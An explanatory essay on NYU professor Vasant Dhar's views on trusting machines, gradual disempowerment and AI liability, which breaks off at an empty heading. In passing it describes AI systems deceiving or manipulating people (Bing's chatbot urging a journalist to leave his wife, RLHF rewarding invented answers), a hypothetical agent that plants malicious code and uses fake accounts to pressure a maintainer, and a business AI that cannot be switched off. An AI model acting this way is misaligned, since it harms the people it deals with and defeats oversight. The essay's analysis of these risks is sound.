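# Vasant Dhar on AI existential risk and AI governance

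## Dhar's rule for trusting machines, before and after ChatGPT

Vasant Dhar is a professor at New York University's Stern School of Business and Center for Data Science who studies when people should let machines make decisions for them. He came into artificial intelligence in 1979 through medical diagnosis. In the 1990s he brought machine learning, in which programs learn rules from data, to Wall Street, where he founded a data-mining group at Morgan Stanley and then, in 1998, the hedge fund SCT Capital. He hosts the podcast Brave New World and published the book *Thinking With Machines* in November 2025. Much of what he has said about AI and its dangers goes back to a question from his trading years, which he described to Gerry Baker of The Wall Street Journal soon after the book came out. He wondered why he was willing to trust an algorithm with his money but hesitated to trust one with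 his health or to take his hands off the wheel of a driverless car.

### The 2016 framework

Dhar's *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To*, published in Harvard Business Review in May 2016, proposes dividing decisions between people and machines according to risk. The article draws on 25 years of building prediction systems for finance, healthcare, education and sports.

The method uses two measurements. Predictability is how often the machine gets the answer right, and cost of error (in 2016 Dhar wrote "cost per error") is how much harm one wrong decision does. According to the NYU Center for Data Science, Dhar plots each problem on a chart called the Decision Automation Map, with predictability on the horizontal axis, from "random" to "sure thing", and cost of error on the vertical axis. A line called the automation frontier slopes upward across the chart, because a machine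 needs to be more reliable when its mistakes do more harm. Machines can take the problems below and to the right of the line, and people should keep the ones above and to the left.

Problems move on this map. More and better data make the machine err less often, which moves a problem to the right and sometimes over the frontier. Anything that lowers the cost of error moves it down, which can also take it over the frontier. Regulation can move a problem up by making a company pay for its program's mistakes, an idea Dhar returns to in his 2023 proposal on AI liability. A single job can also fall on both sides of the frontier, so that machines take over the predictable parts while people keep the parts where the cost of error is high.

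Dhar presented the same idea to a general audience in a 2018 TEDx talk, *When Should We Trust Machines?*, calling it the "trust matrix". His examples were investing, sports, driverless cars and social media.

### A worked example

Multiplying the error rate by the cost of one error gives the average loss per decision, and a limit on that loss can stand in for the frontier. Dhar gave Baker accuracy figures of 50 to 54% for his own trading algorithms, perhaps 75 to 80% in healthcare, and 99.999999% for driverless cars. The table's error rates for trading and diabetes come from those ranges. All its other figures, including the costs, are invented for illustration, as is the limit of $50 per decision.

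| Decision | Error rate | Cost of one error | Average loss | Side of the $50 line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trade | 48% | $100 | $48 | Machine |
| Filtering one email for spam | 1% | $5 | $0.05 | Machine |
| Predicting one patient's diabetes | 20% | $10,000 | $2,000 | Human |
| One trip in a driverless car | 1 in 100,000 | $10 million | $100 | Human |

The car in this table errs 48,000 times less often than the trading program, but its average cost from errors is still twice as high. To cross the line, it would have to make only one serious error in 200,000 trips. The diabetes program needs a larger improvement. Its error rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.5% through better patient records, unless a doctor reviewed its answers to reduce the cost of each mistake.

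Another advantage of trading is that a small edge is enough if it is repeated often. If each winning trade earns $100 and each losing trade loses $100, a program that is right 52% of the time makes an average of $4 per trade, or $4,000 over a thousand trades. Dhar compares this to tennis, where by his account Boris Becker won only 52% of points but almost 80% of matches.

The verdict also depends on what counts as one decision. If Dhar's figure of 99.999999% applied to whole trips, the average loss would be ten cents per trip, and the car would be far safer to trust than the trading program. If it applied to each split-second judgment, and the car made ten of those a second, a half-hour trip would contain 18,000 judgments and the average loss would be $1,800. Dhar's figure seems to describe something narrower than either, namely how well a machine can tell a tree from a lane marking.

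So the product of the two numbers can't fully explain his hesitation. He probably also hesitates because a trader can make up a loss on later trades, while a passenger killed in a crash has no later trips. Dhar told Baker, "I can afford to lose 48, 49% of the time," provided the bets are diversified.

### What Dhar wrote about regulation before 2022

Social media is hard to place on a map like this one because when a platform's algorithm promotes something harmful, the platform itself loses little and the damage is to users or an election. Almost all of Dhar's writing on regulation in these years is about that problem.

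This history starts with the 2016 US presidential election. Dhar then edited the journal Big Data, and his editorial *Should We Regulate Digital Platforms?* introduced a special issue on computational propaganda. He warned that hostile governments or groups could use platforms as weapons at very little expense, and he thought it was time to consider changes "to preempt potentially worse consequences", though he later became wary of preemptive rules. His 2017 opinion piece for CNBC, *Social Media Platforms Present Dangerous Issues For Society*, revisited Facebook's 2012 experiment on its users' moods, which he said no university review board would have approved.

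Dhar proposed "know your customer" rules, like those that require banks to verify who their customers are, so that platforms would at least know who was paying them. Within months he told Yahoo Finance that this was too weak, in remarks excerpted in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses how the regulation of financial services* (2018). Techdirt quoted his proposal in *How 'Regulating Facebook' Could Make Everyone's Concerns Worse, Not Better*, among several that it thought would miss the real problems.

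In *What Lawmakers Need to Do to Police Online Content* (2018), Dhar argued that Facebook's roughly 20,000 human moderators were no long-term solution and that algorithms would have to do the policing, an approach he called "morals as code". In *3 Ways to Increase Social Media Platforms' Transparency* (2020), he asked whether platforms kept an audit trail of what their algorithms did, and recalled that banks had misbehaved for decades while nobody was looking. In January 2021, after Facebook and Twitter had removed President Trump, he objected in *'Nationalize' Facebook and Twitter as Public Goods* that Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from suits over what users post, protected them from any liability.

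The dangers in these articles come from people misusing platforms and companies chasing advertising revenue, and none of the articles is about catastrophic AI risk. Dhar came closer to that subject in a comment to The Outline, which appears in NYU Stern's *Professor Vasant Dhar discusses the future of artificial intelligence* (2017). He said machines could now learn on their own, "and you have no idea whether it's learning desirable things or undesirable things."

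Dhar's podcast, Brave New World, went further into AI risk than his articles of the period, which focused on Facebook. Its early guests, according to the NYU Center for Data Science, included Brian Christian, who wrote a book on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend. On September 2, 2021, the podcast released an episode with the computer scientist Stuart Russell on the existential risk of AI, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Dhar evidently knew the argument and thought it deserved an hour of his listeners' time.

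### What ChatGPT changed

Dhar tells the history of AI as a series of bottlenecks. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which he wrote some months after ChatGPT appeared, divides it into four stages:

- Expert systems, from the late 1960s to the late 1980s, ran on rules that engineers extracted from human specialists. The extraction could take years, and the systems broke down as they grew.
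- Machine learning replaced the specialist with data, but people still had to translate the world into features a program could use, such as "inflammation" in place of the scan itself.
- Deep learning removed much of that work, because layered neural networks could take in raw images, sound and text.
- General intelligence, Dhar's name for the current stage, began with large models that developers train on a great mass of human writing and that can then turn to almost any subject.

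Dhar thinks common sense separates the last stage from the others. He had spent several months at MCC, a laboratory in Austin where Doug Lenat's team was trying to write common sense down as explicit rules. In his talk with Baker, he called this older approach "a colossal flop." Later, by what he regards as pure luck, engineers who only wanted software to complete sentences found that it could not do this fluently without learning a great deal about the world.

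Dhar accepted this gradually. In the 2023 paper he still held that machines had less common sense than people, citing a sentence about a trophy that would not fit into a suitcase "because it was too small". ChatGPT identified the trophy, not the suitcase, as too small. By the time he spoke to Baker, he had dropped that reservation, and he described the boundary between expertise and common sense as dissolved.

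In 2015 Dhar discussed with Scott Galloway, a fellow NYU professor, whether people should trust their money to a robot. Galloway concluded that trading floors would disappear but that private equity and venture capital were safe, and Dhar agreed. Dhar now says he is "not sure" they are safe, because machines can now know about the world. His main example is a program he helped build.

That program is DBOT, which values companies in the style of Aswath Damodaran, an NYU colleague of Dhar's who is famous for his valuations. Dhar told Baker that he would not have imagined such a program seven or eight years earlier. Dhar and Sedoc (2025) explain in *DBOT* that nobody then had a theory of long-term investing precise enough to program, and there was too little data for a machine to learn one. Language models supplied the missing general knowledge, and Damodaran had published thousands of valuations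 for DBOT to imitate.

When Dhar and Sedoc trained a model further on Damodaran's blog, it picked up his prose style but not his analysis. Commercial "deep research" tools mostly blended other people's valuations from the internet. Splitting the work among several AI agents, each with a narrow task, worked better. One agent feeds sales growth, operating margin, the cost of capital, and sales per dollar of capital into Damodaran's own spreadsheet model. Others gather news or compare the company with its rivals, and a supervising agent puts the report together. Dhar expects the system to replace mediocre analysts and make the best ones more productive.

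Long-term trading sat at the "random" end of the 2016 map. Nothing in the DBOT work suggests that markets have since become easier to predict, and Dhar still doubts that anyone will get past 52 or 53%. But a machine can now do a kind of work that it previously could not attempt, and the map has no axis for that change.

### Where the rule strains

The rule grew out of narrow prediction systems, which make the same kind of decision repeatedly and can be scored against past data by their owners. Language models are harder to score, because if an answer depends on how the question is phrased, there is no single error rate to plot. In November 2024, Dhar and Sedoc asked ChatGPT for a yes or no on buying several investments with a one-year horizon, and it approved all of them except Nvidia. Minutes later they asked essentially the same question in slightly different words, and it reversed its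 answers on both Nvidia and the Chinese carmaker BYD.

A good test score is also not enough to justify trusting a model. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes a finding by D'Amour and colleagues that one training process can produce many models that perform identically on standard measures but behave very differently in use, because of arbitrary choices such as the random number used to start training. Two such models would share a point on Dhar's map but deserve different amounts of trust. Judging by DBOT, Dhar's answer is to recreate the conditions under which his rule worked, by building a system from small components that he can test one at a time and running the whole system on historical data. That seems sensible for valuing companies, but it is less clear how anyone would do it for a general-purpose assistant.

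The rule also assumes that errors are independent. In the trading example, a thousand independent trades give an average daily profit of $4,000 with a typical swing of about $3,160 either way, so the program loses money on roughly one day in ten. If each pair of trades has a correlation of just 0.01, meaning they are slightly more likely to go wrong together, the swing grows to about $10,500 and the program loses money on more than one day in three, even though its error rate is the same. When millions of people rely on the same model, its errors are likely to be correlated too.

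The rule is even harder to apply to rare catastrophes. To be 95% confident that the car in the table makes fewer than one serious error in 200,000 trips, an engineer would need to watch about 600,000 trips without one. That is feasible for cars, but not for an event that could happen only once, has no obvious limit on its harm, and won't appear in the record until it happens. Multiplying an unknown probability by an unbounded harm gives no guidance, and I don't expect better data to change that. The map also can't detect gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of control that Dhar now fears most, because each step might pass the test on its own.

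### The AI physician

Medicine was one of Dhar's standard examples of a high cost of error. He told Baker that he was unwilling to accept the consequences of a missed cancer. Yet in August 2026 he strongly backed the idea of an AI primary care physician.

Better accuracy explains part of this change. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* cites a 2024 study by Brodeur and colleagues in which a language model consistently diagnosed real emergency-room cases more accurately than experienced attending physicians. Its lead was widest at triage, when doctors know least about the patient. But that result was already public when Dhar spoke to Baker and still described himself as reluctant, so it cannot fully explain the change.

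Dhar's complaints about human doctors may matter as much. He told Baker that two experienced urologists could not explain his high level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate trouble. He blamed hurried appointments and the lack of any systematic record of what happens to patients afterward. He wanted a doctor who could tell him how thousands of cases like his had turned out, and he expected patients to eventually trust machines much more, or at least to trust physicians who used them.

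This adds a comparison that the 2016 map lacks. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a doctor misdiagnoses 25% of difficult cases and a machine 20%, with each mistake costing $10,000. The machine's average loss is $2,000, far above the $50 line, so the original rule would leave the decision with the doctor, even though the doctor's average loss is $2,500. A patient who must choose between them should prefer the machine. Primary care also includes many decisions where mistakes cost little, such as renewing a prescription or ordering a routine test, which the original rule would readily give to the machine.

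On this reading, Dhar can support the AI physician without having changed his mind about how harmful a missed cancer is. Correlated errors are still a problem, though. Different doctors make different mistakes, and some patients get a second opinion from a doctor who does not share the first one's blind spot. If one model sees all the patients, the second opinion may come from the same model and repeat the mistake.

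## Whether AI could take control, and how seriously Dhar takes alignment

Late in their conversation, Baker asked Dhar about the "Frankenstein's monster theory of AI". He meant the warning from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, that people may be creating machines that will control or even destroy them. Dhar contrasted Hinton's view with that of Yann LeCun, another founder of the field and Dhar's colleague at NYU. He summarized LeCun's view as saying that nobody designs these machines to be evil and that "we'll figure it out." Dhar's own view was that machines don't need to be evil to take over, because people may give them control without realizing it, through "a gradual disempowerment".

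In *Godfather of AI*, a June 2025 podcast interview, Hinton separates the harm that people could do with AI, such as making bioweapons or manipulating elections, from the danger of a superintelligence that escapes human control. He thinks researchers urgently need to find out how to stop such a system from wanting to harm humanity, and he is not certain that they can. LeCun finds discussions of existential risk ridiculous, according to The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World*, and expects AI to bring a new era of prosperity. He describes AI as an amplifier of human intelligence. The usual argument for his side is that intelligence doesn't imply a desire for power, because people's drive to dominate one another came from evolution and engineers have no reason to build one into a machine.

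Hinton and LeCun disagree about what a very capable machine would try to do. Dhar's answer is mostly about how people will act, so it could be correct whichever of them is right.

### The Huxley comparison

Dhar thinks people could give up control to machines because each step is convenient. He calls this view "Huxleyian", after Aldous Huxley, whose 1932 novel *Brave New World* also supplied the name of Dhar's podcast and the subtitle of his book. The government in the novel seldom needs force. It conditions people from birth and gives them a drug that keeps them content, so hardly anyone misses their lost freedom.

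His main example is hiring. A program screens the applicant's CV, and increasingly an AI conducts the interview too, which makes the machine a "gatekeeper" of human activity. Each employer may have a good reason for this, such as having thousands of applications to read, but it causes trouble when they all do it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a qualified applicant tries ten companies, and that human screeners wrongly reject qualified people 30% of the time. If the ten screeners judge independently, the chance that all of them reject her is about 6 in a million. If all ten companies instead use the same program, which wrongly rejects only 10% of qualified people but gives the same verdict every time, she has a 10% chance of being rejected everywhere, even though each company now turns away fewer qualified people.

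In an interview with The Motley Fool (2026), an investment site, recorded on December 28, 2025, Dhar repeated the point he had made to Baker. The site's analyst Asit Sharma asked whether the world was closer to governing AI or to being governed by it. Dhar said he feared a slide into a Huxleyan world and again used the example of the job applicant. He added that the slide could happen without anyone programming a machine to do harm.

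Hiring is an odd example of a Huxleyan world, though, because applicants don't enjoy it. Dhar told The Motley Fool that it is "not a warm fuzzy feeling." His own use of digital maps, which he described in the same interview, is a better example because he chose them freely, for convenience, and let a skill decline. He thinks he has become worse at finding his way, and he now sometimes navigates without the maps to maintain the skill.

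The two examples need different remedies. Dhar told The Motley Fool that the burden is mainly on consumers to be aware of how they use AI. That advice works for maps, but awareness doesn't help a job applicant when the employer has chosen to interview with AI, because an applicant who refuses loses the job.

### What Dhar rejects

Dhar was talking about work, not existential risk, when he told Baker, "I don't buy the doom and gloom scenario". Baker had asked whether people would keep any edge over machines in fields such as finance, medicine and journalism, and Hinton's name had not yet come up. The scenario Dhar meant was one in which there would be "nothing left for us to do", and he allowed that it was possible.

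Dhar instead expects a "bifurcation of humanity". He thinks AI will make people who already know a subject more capable, because they can ask good questions and notice when its answers are made up. He expects people who just want the answer to stop exercising their minds and decline.

Dhar does not appear to have ever given a probability of catastrophe. Neither Baker nor Sharma got a number from him, although Sharma's question invited one. His reply to a related question may explain why. When asked how much AI would improve people's work and how much it would displace them, he said he didn't know and that it depended partly on "us". If he thinks the outcome is still a matter of choice, he has some reason not to forecast it. But without a number, readers can't tell whether he thinks permanent loss of control is a 1% risk or a 30% risk, and those would justify very different policies.

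The publicity around Dhar is closer to Hinton's warnings than Dhar's own statements are. The announcement of Brave New World's 2021 episode with Stuart Russell asked how people could stop a more intelligent entity from taking control. NYU Stern's page describes *Thinking With Machines* as explaining what needs attention "before the machine gets away from us." When Dhar answers questions on the subject, he talks about people "ceding" power.

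### Truth, deception and human feedback

Dhar takes alignment seriously, although he usually discusses it as a problem of truth. He told Baker that developers design language models to make sense, and that truth is "an afterthought". Training a model to predict the next words rewards text that fits, whether or not it is true. Dhar therefore considers "hallucination" a misnomer for a model's false statements. In his view, the machines make everything up, including the parts that turn out to be true.

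He also thinks models have picked up bad habits from their human sources, including the tendency "to lie, to deceive, to manipulate." He told Baker that companies have so far managed to "keep a reasonable lid on it", but that there is no guarantee they will continue to. He has a similar concern about facts, and wonders how far the models would follow if credible scientists began to describe the moon landings as a hoax. The companies work hard to find good data and to keep models from learning from their own output, but Dhar sees no guarantee that they will succeed.

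The lid is largely reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Dhar describes it as armies of people telling the model that an answer is wrong, inappropriate, sexist or racist. In the standard version, the developer shows people two answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It then trains a second program to predict these choices by giving every answer a score. If answer A scores *a* and answer B scores *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), so an answer that scores one point higher has about a 73% chance of being preferred. The developer then adjusts the language model until it tends to produce high-scoring answers.

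This process rewards truth only as far as the people comparing the answers can recognize it. Suppose, to simplify, that they give one point to an answer that looks right, 0.3 points to an honest "I don't know", and nothing to an answer they can see is wrong. If the raters miss an invented answer 40% of the time, inventing one earns 0.4 points on average, more than the 0.3 for "I don't know". Training would then teach the model to invent answers to the questions that the raters are worst at checking. This supports Dhar's claim that the method comes without a guarantee, and it suggests that the method can sometimes make the problem worse.

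Human feedback also brings in somebody's norms. Raters can check a date against a reference book, but they need a standard to decide whether an answer is inappropriate, and standards differ between countries. A company that writes its raters' instructions in California will build some Californian norms into a product that people use in Cairo and Jakarta.

Dhar says the machines don't know whether what they produce is true, but a few sentences later he says they have learned to lie, which requires knowing, in some sense, that a statement is false. If models can't tell true from false, the obvious remedies are better data and better fact-checking. If they can tell and sometimes deceive anyway, developers have the harder job of getting them to report what they know. Deception may also have sources other than imitation. A model rewarded for finishing tasks could learn to deceive because deception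 helps it finish them, even if its training text contained no lies.

Guests on Dhar's podcast who work on these questions include the alignment researcher Sam Bowman in 2023 and the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou in 2026. Dhar does not necessarily share their views. The description of a language model as a "fiction machine" resembles Dhar's remark that machines make everything up, but it comes from *The Fiction Machine*, an article by Bottou and Bernhard Schölkopf. The article summarizes their earlier argument, in *Borges and AI* (2023), that people on both sides of the AI debate rely on images from science fiction. They say one should ask whether those images describe the machine at all before asking whether it will rebel. Dhar may well sympathize with this argument, but he has not dismissed the possibility of a takeover.

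### Whether gradual disempowerment is an existential risk

Existential risk includes permanent loss of control as well as extinction, so whether Dhar's fear counts as existential depends mostly on whether people could take back the decisions they had handed to AI. They could take back the screening of CVs, since an employer could rehire its human recruiters next year, or a legislature could require it to.

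Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a slow loss of control can become permanent. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments need taxpayers and officials, and companies need workers. If machines can do all this work more cheaply, institutions have less reason to care what people want, and those that keep relying on people lose out to competitors. People then lack the leverage to reverse the change. Raymond Douglas, a co-author, explained the premise to Woodhouse in *The Slow Way*: "If AI gets capable enough, there won't be anything that only humans can do."

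Another co-author, David Duvenaud, drew a comparison with the English aristocracy in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections. They could see what was happening, but most of the new wealth still went to other people. The comparison is helpful but somewhat reassuring, since aristocrats who lost power generally kept their lives and often their houses. The people who replaced them were human and shared most of their needs. Machines would not need food or clean air, so a society run for their benefit might not preserve either.

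This is why Krueger (2026), who also worked on the paper, treats gradual disempowerment as a possible route to extinction. He thinks extinction could be more likely than not, and he wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Dhar also uses the phrase "gradual disempowerment" but reaches much milder conclusions.

Dhar and Duvenaud differ on how people would lose control. Dhar thinks it would happen through inattention and habit, so recognizing the problem is a large part of the cure. The aristocrats in Duvenaud's example lost control even though they knew what was happening. Dhar also doubts that machines will leave people with nothing to do. If institutions still need some human workers, the argument that the loss of control would be permanent is much weaker. The bifurcation Dhar expects would leave many people dependent and a smaller group very powerful. That would be bad,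 but as long as the smaller group stayed in charge, humanity as a whole would not have lost control of its future.

Gradual disempowerment can be an existential risk, but the examples Dhar uses most do not show that it is one. His case would be stronger if he gave more weight to having changed his mind about whether private equity and venture capital were safe from automation. If his estimate of what only people can do keeps shrinking, he will end up close to Douglas's premise.

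In another example, which comes closer to a permanent loss of control, Dhar imagines a machine that runs a business so well that it carries on after its owner dies. He asked Baker whether such a machine could hire and fire a board or sign contracts, and whether people could "just turn them off when we want to". If people could not, and there were many such businesses, the loss of control could become permanent without anyone intending it.

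### Harm without evil intent

The dead owner's machine only keeps working. An AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answers questions, could behave worse. For example, a developer might test an agent's hacking skills, give it internet access and leave it unsupervised. To finish its task, the agent might submit malicious code to a real software project and create fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. It could do this even though nobody had told it to harm anyone or put it in charge of anything.

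Suppose also that this imaginary agent would call such an attack harmful if asked separately. Teaching it more about harm would then do little good, because it would already have the knowledge and fail to act on it. Dhar's remarks about truth offer little help with such an agent.

The imagined case also points to a weakness in how Dhar divides the debate. He presents his view as the one that doesn't depend on machines being evil, but Hinton's doesn't depend on that either. A machine could seek control because control is useful for almost any goal, just as a company can ruin a rival without hating it. Hinton and Dhar differ over whether machines take power or people hand it over. Someone who worries only about the handover will track how many decisions machines make, but may neglect what an agent does with the access it already has.

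Dhar could reasonably reply that people made the attack in the imagined case possible by connecting the agent to the internet and not watching it. On this account, the machine misbehaves because people have given it too much freedom, which is close to what he has been warning about. He could add that an invented case doesn't show how often real agents would act this way.

The reply is only partly convincing. Giving a model internet access is a much smaller concession than letting it hire people or run a company. If an agent with so little authority would create fake accounts to get its way, people could lose control well before they had given much of it away. The two dangers also make each other worse. An agent that deceives people does more damage the more control they have given it, and people who have stopped checking its work are less likely to catch it. Dhar's theory allows for this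 interaction, though his examples don't include it.

### An AI on the board

In August 2026 Dhar also backed the idea of giving an AI a seat on a company's board. This seems to conflict with his fear that people are ceding power to machines. A board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, so its members are more powerful gatekeepers than any program that screens CVs.

The two positions can be reconciled. Dhar fears a transfer of power that nobody notices, whereas the other directors know when an AI has a board seat, and they can outvote it. Executives who privately ask a chatbot what to do and present the answer as their own judgment may be giving away more power with less scrutiny.

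But outvoting the machine only works if the other directors think for themselves. Take a board of eight people and one AI, and suppose each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the rest. The AI's vote decides the outcome only when the people split four to four, which happens 27% of the time. Now suppose two of the eight get into the habit of voting with the AI because it is usually right. The AI still has only one vote in nine, but it is now part of a bloc of three that decides the outcome 78% of the time.

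That is the kind of gradual disempowerment Dhar describes, and it could happen even in a boardroom where everyone knows about the AI. Directors could reduce the risk by writing down their own views before they see the AI's, and by keeping the power to remove it. Backing an AI board member is compatible with Dhar's fear if both safeguards are in place. Otherwise, having the AI sit openly on the board offers little protection, because the directors may not notice how rarely they now disagree with it.

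## What rules Dhar wants for AI

Directors can write safeguards for an AI on their own board, but most people affected by AI have no such say. To protect them, Dhar wants to rely mainly on liability, a legal duty to pay for harm after it happens, along with a few outright bans. He is wary of other rules that forbid a use of AI, or set conditions on it, before it has hurt anyone.

### The Bill of Liabilities

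In *Why It's Time to Safeguard Against AI Liability*, Dhar (2023) proposed an AI "Bill of Liabilities". The Hill published the article on April 7, about two weeks after an open letter called for a pause in building systems such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Dhar cited the letter's warning that AI products could do serious harm. He didn't endorse the pause or discuss its terms, and his remark that "the genie is out of the AI bottle" suggests he thought it was too late to pause.

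Dhar saw two new kinds of risk. The first is that AI now behaves more like an agent than a tool and deals directly with the world, although nobody understands how it works. Human feedback can also fail to suppress what he called the "dark side" of such systems. His example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to persuade the journalist Kevin Roose to leave his wife even though Roose kept saying he was happily married. The second risk is that customers can adapt pre-trained models to uses the developers never planned. Dhar compared this to electricity, whose inventors did not foresee most of its uses. He worried about scams aimed at vulnerable people and did not find it difficult to imagine "society-destroying outcomes".

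According to *Why it's time to safeguard against AI liability* in The Hill, Dhar wanted AI operators to pay when their systems cause "demonstrable harm". The harms he listed were terrorism, money laundering, damage to mental health, and the manipulation of markets or populations. His model was pollution law, which makes a company liable for the damage if it knowingly releases a toxic effluent. He thought markets would not solve the problem unless companies faced a credible threat of liability.

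Dhar doesn't specify in the article who counts as an operator. He sometimes writes "creators" and sometimes "operators", but his second risk arises when these are different companies. If a startup turns a general model into a therapy app and the app harms a patient, the startup chose the use and the developer built the model, so a law would have to divide liability between them.

Dhar also doesn't say whether a careful company would have to pay. He wanted repercussions for products released "without sufficient analysis and oversight", which sounds like negligence, the failure to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a company is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. This test is close to Dhar's rule for trusting machines.

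Suppose, with invented figures, that $20 million of testing would reduce the chance of a $1 billion disaster from 5% to 1%. The testing prevents an average of $40 million in harm, so a company that skips it is negligent. If a company does the testing and the disaster happens anyway, it owes nothing. Under strict liability, the main alternative to negligence, it would owe the full $1 billion however careful it had been, so it would have a reason to look for further precautions or to decide that even a 1% chance was too high to release the product.

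### Prohibitions and the free society

By the time *Thinking With Machines* came out in November 2025, Dhar had widened his proposal into three questions about governance, which he calls restrictions, obligations and rights. The question about restrictions is whether people should keep machines out of some areas of life altogether. He asked Baker whether it would be acceptable for a robot to come to someone's home and arrest them for not paying taxes.

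Dhar would "probably" forbid this. He told Baker that the choice was about the kind of free society and democracy people want and had nothing to do with innovation. For most other uses, he thinks telling companies in advance that they "can't do A, B or C" could stifle innovation, so the law should settle who pays when things go wrong.

The robot is an easy case, because banning robots that arrest taxpayers would hurt few companies. An AI companion for twelve-year-olds is harder. It is a commercial product, so a ban would block some innovation, but it may also change how children learn to form friendships, and so affect the society they live in as adults. Dhar offers no test for cases that fall on both sides of his line. His rule could allow many prohibitions or almost none, depending on how broadly one reads "free society".

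Dhar (2025), in *DOGE is Using AI the Wrong Way*, criticized the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting initiative, for using a language model to judge whether federal workers were essential based on their own short summaries of what they did. He pointed out that someone who writes "I answer peoples' questions" may be the person a whole office depends on, and that firing such people by mistake is very damaging. He would have asked the workers' bosses and colleagues.

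Dhar preferred using AI to evaluate large programs, such as the F-35 fighter, which he put at roughly $2 trillion. Engineers would first test the system on older weapons programs whose results are known. In The Hill's *DOGE is using AI the wrong way*, he also asked who should be allowed to train such a system, who could question it, and how they could use the answers. He thought the president should have the authority to train and question it, probably with a national security committee following a defined process for choosing the data and checking the responses. Any action would have to respect due process, and he wanted strong oversight from Congress.

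These are advance restrictions, since the committee and its process would have to exist before the AI answered anything. Dhar seems to object to such rules mainly when they apply to private companies. The difference makes sense because a company that expects to pay damages may take more care, but a president who misuses AI doesn't personally pay for the harm.

### A duty of care for chatbots

Dhar asks whether an AI should owe its users a duty of care, as a physician or a mental health professional does. He told Baker that "none of this exists in AI". He worries most about children between 10 and 16 who believe a chatbot cares about them. His NYU colleague Jonathan Haidt has argued that social media harmed children, and Dhar expects AI companions to have the same effect "on steroids".

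Dhar discussed with Baker the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. (The published transcript gives the name as "Scott Sewell".) Setzer had been having sexualized conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. By Dhar's account, Setzer thought the chatbot was encouraging him to kill himself so that they could live together in a kind of utopia. Dhar said the boy had not realized it was just a machine with "no idea what it was talking about".

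Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reported that a court filing on January 7, 2026 showed she had reached a settlement with Character.AI, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The defendants also settled four other cases. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the case for good cause. The parties did not disclose the terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability (Fortune, 2026).

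Dhar's claim that no duty of care exists for AI is too strong. The families sued under existing law, and their claims included product liability and negligence, which requires a duty of care. But the Garcia case ended in a settlement, so no jury decided whether the companies had owed Setzer such a duty or had broken it. The next family will have to argue the point again.

Other lawsuits may produce an answer, including several product liability suits over ChatGPT that Tiffany Brown, a lawyer at Tech Justice Law, discussed on the podcast Margin of Thought. She holds that a disclaimer such as "for entertainment purposes only" doesn't free a company from responsibility, and that courts are starting to treat generative AI as a defective product. Tech Policy Press' *AI companies should be liable for the illegal conduct of AI chatbots* adds that such rules would really apply to the people who decide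 what a chatbot's character can say. This makes Dhar's idea easier to put into law, because the company can owe the duty on behalf of a machine that can't feel shame or lose a license.

It is less clear what the duty would require. A therapist whose patient talks about suicide must act, for example by arranging emergency help. A companion chatbot might have to drop its character, give the user a crisis line and, for a child, alert a parent. Each of these steps has drawbacks. For example, teenagers who expect the chatbot to tell their parents may stop confiding in it and tell nobody.

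"In physical health, I'm very optimistic. In mental health, not so," Dhar told Fischer on an episode of his podcast, *Thinking with Machines with Vasant Dhar*. That fits his support for an AI physician, whose diagnoses a doctor can check against a scan or a blood test. An AI companion's mistakes are harder to count, and the user may enjoy them.

In November 2025, as chatbots began to offer intimate content, Dhar warned that people who used them for it were "playing with fire" because of the personal data they were handing over. He had called for rules on training data in his 2023 article but did not specify any.

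### Rights, and the comparison with corporations

On rights, Dhar asks how much an AI agent should be allowed to do by itself. His example is again the business machine that outlives its owner. He suggested to Baker that the corporation might be a useful model for deciding what such a machine may do. A corporation isn't a person, but it can own property, sue, and outlive its founders.

The comparison is weaker on liability because an AI agent may act with no human officeholder behind it. In a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan traces nonhuman legal persons, including Hindu idols and rivers, from ancient Rome to the modern corporation. All of them have acted through human officeholders whom the law can find, question, prosecute and replace. If the dead owner's machine cheats a supplier, the supplier can sue the business for whatever money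 it has, but there may be no manager to punish or remove.

A threat might not work on the machine itself either. People usually control those who act for them through pay, supervision and the possibility of a lawsuit. Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* why these methods may fail with AI agents. Rhee concludes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?* that nothing should run a firm unless the law can hold it to duties and make it accountable. By that standard, when its owner died, the machine would have to stop or find a human boss.

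Salib and Goldstein (2026) take the opposite view and would give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue, which they think would make people safer. They argue that under present law, humans and advanced AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

An example with invented numbers shows how rights could help. Suppose each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1. If AIs could own things and make binding agreements, trade might raise the value of mutual peace from 3 to 5 for each side, which is more than the 4 from attacking a peaceful partner. A side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking too,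 so the rights would make peace possible but not guarantee it.

This argument depends on AIs having goals of their own and being strong enough to threaten people. Even if both are true, Dhar's fear of gradual disempowerment is a reason to be careful, because an AI that can own property can keep accumulating it. He has asked whether AI should have corporate rights, but he hasn't said that it should.

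### Who would enforce the rules

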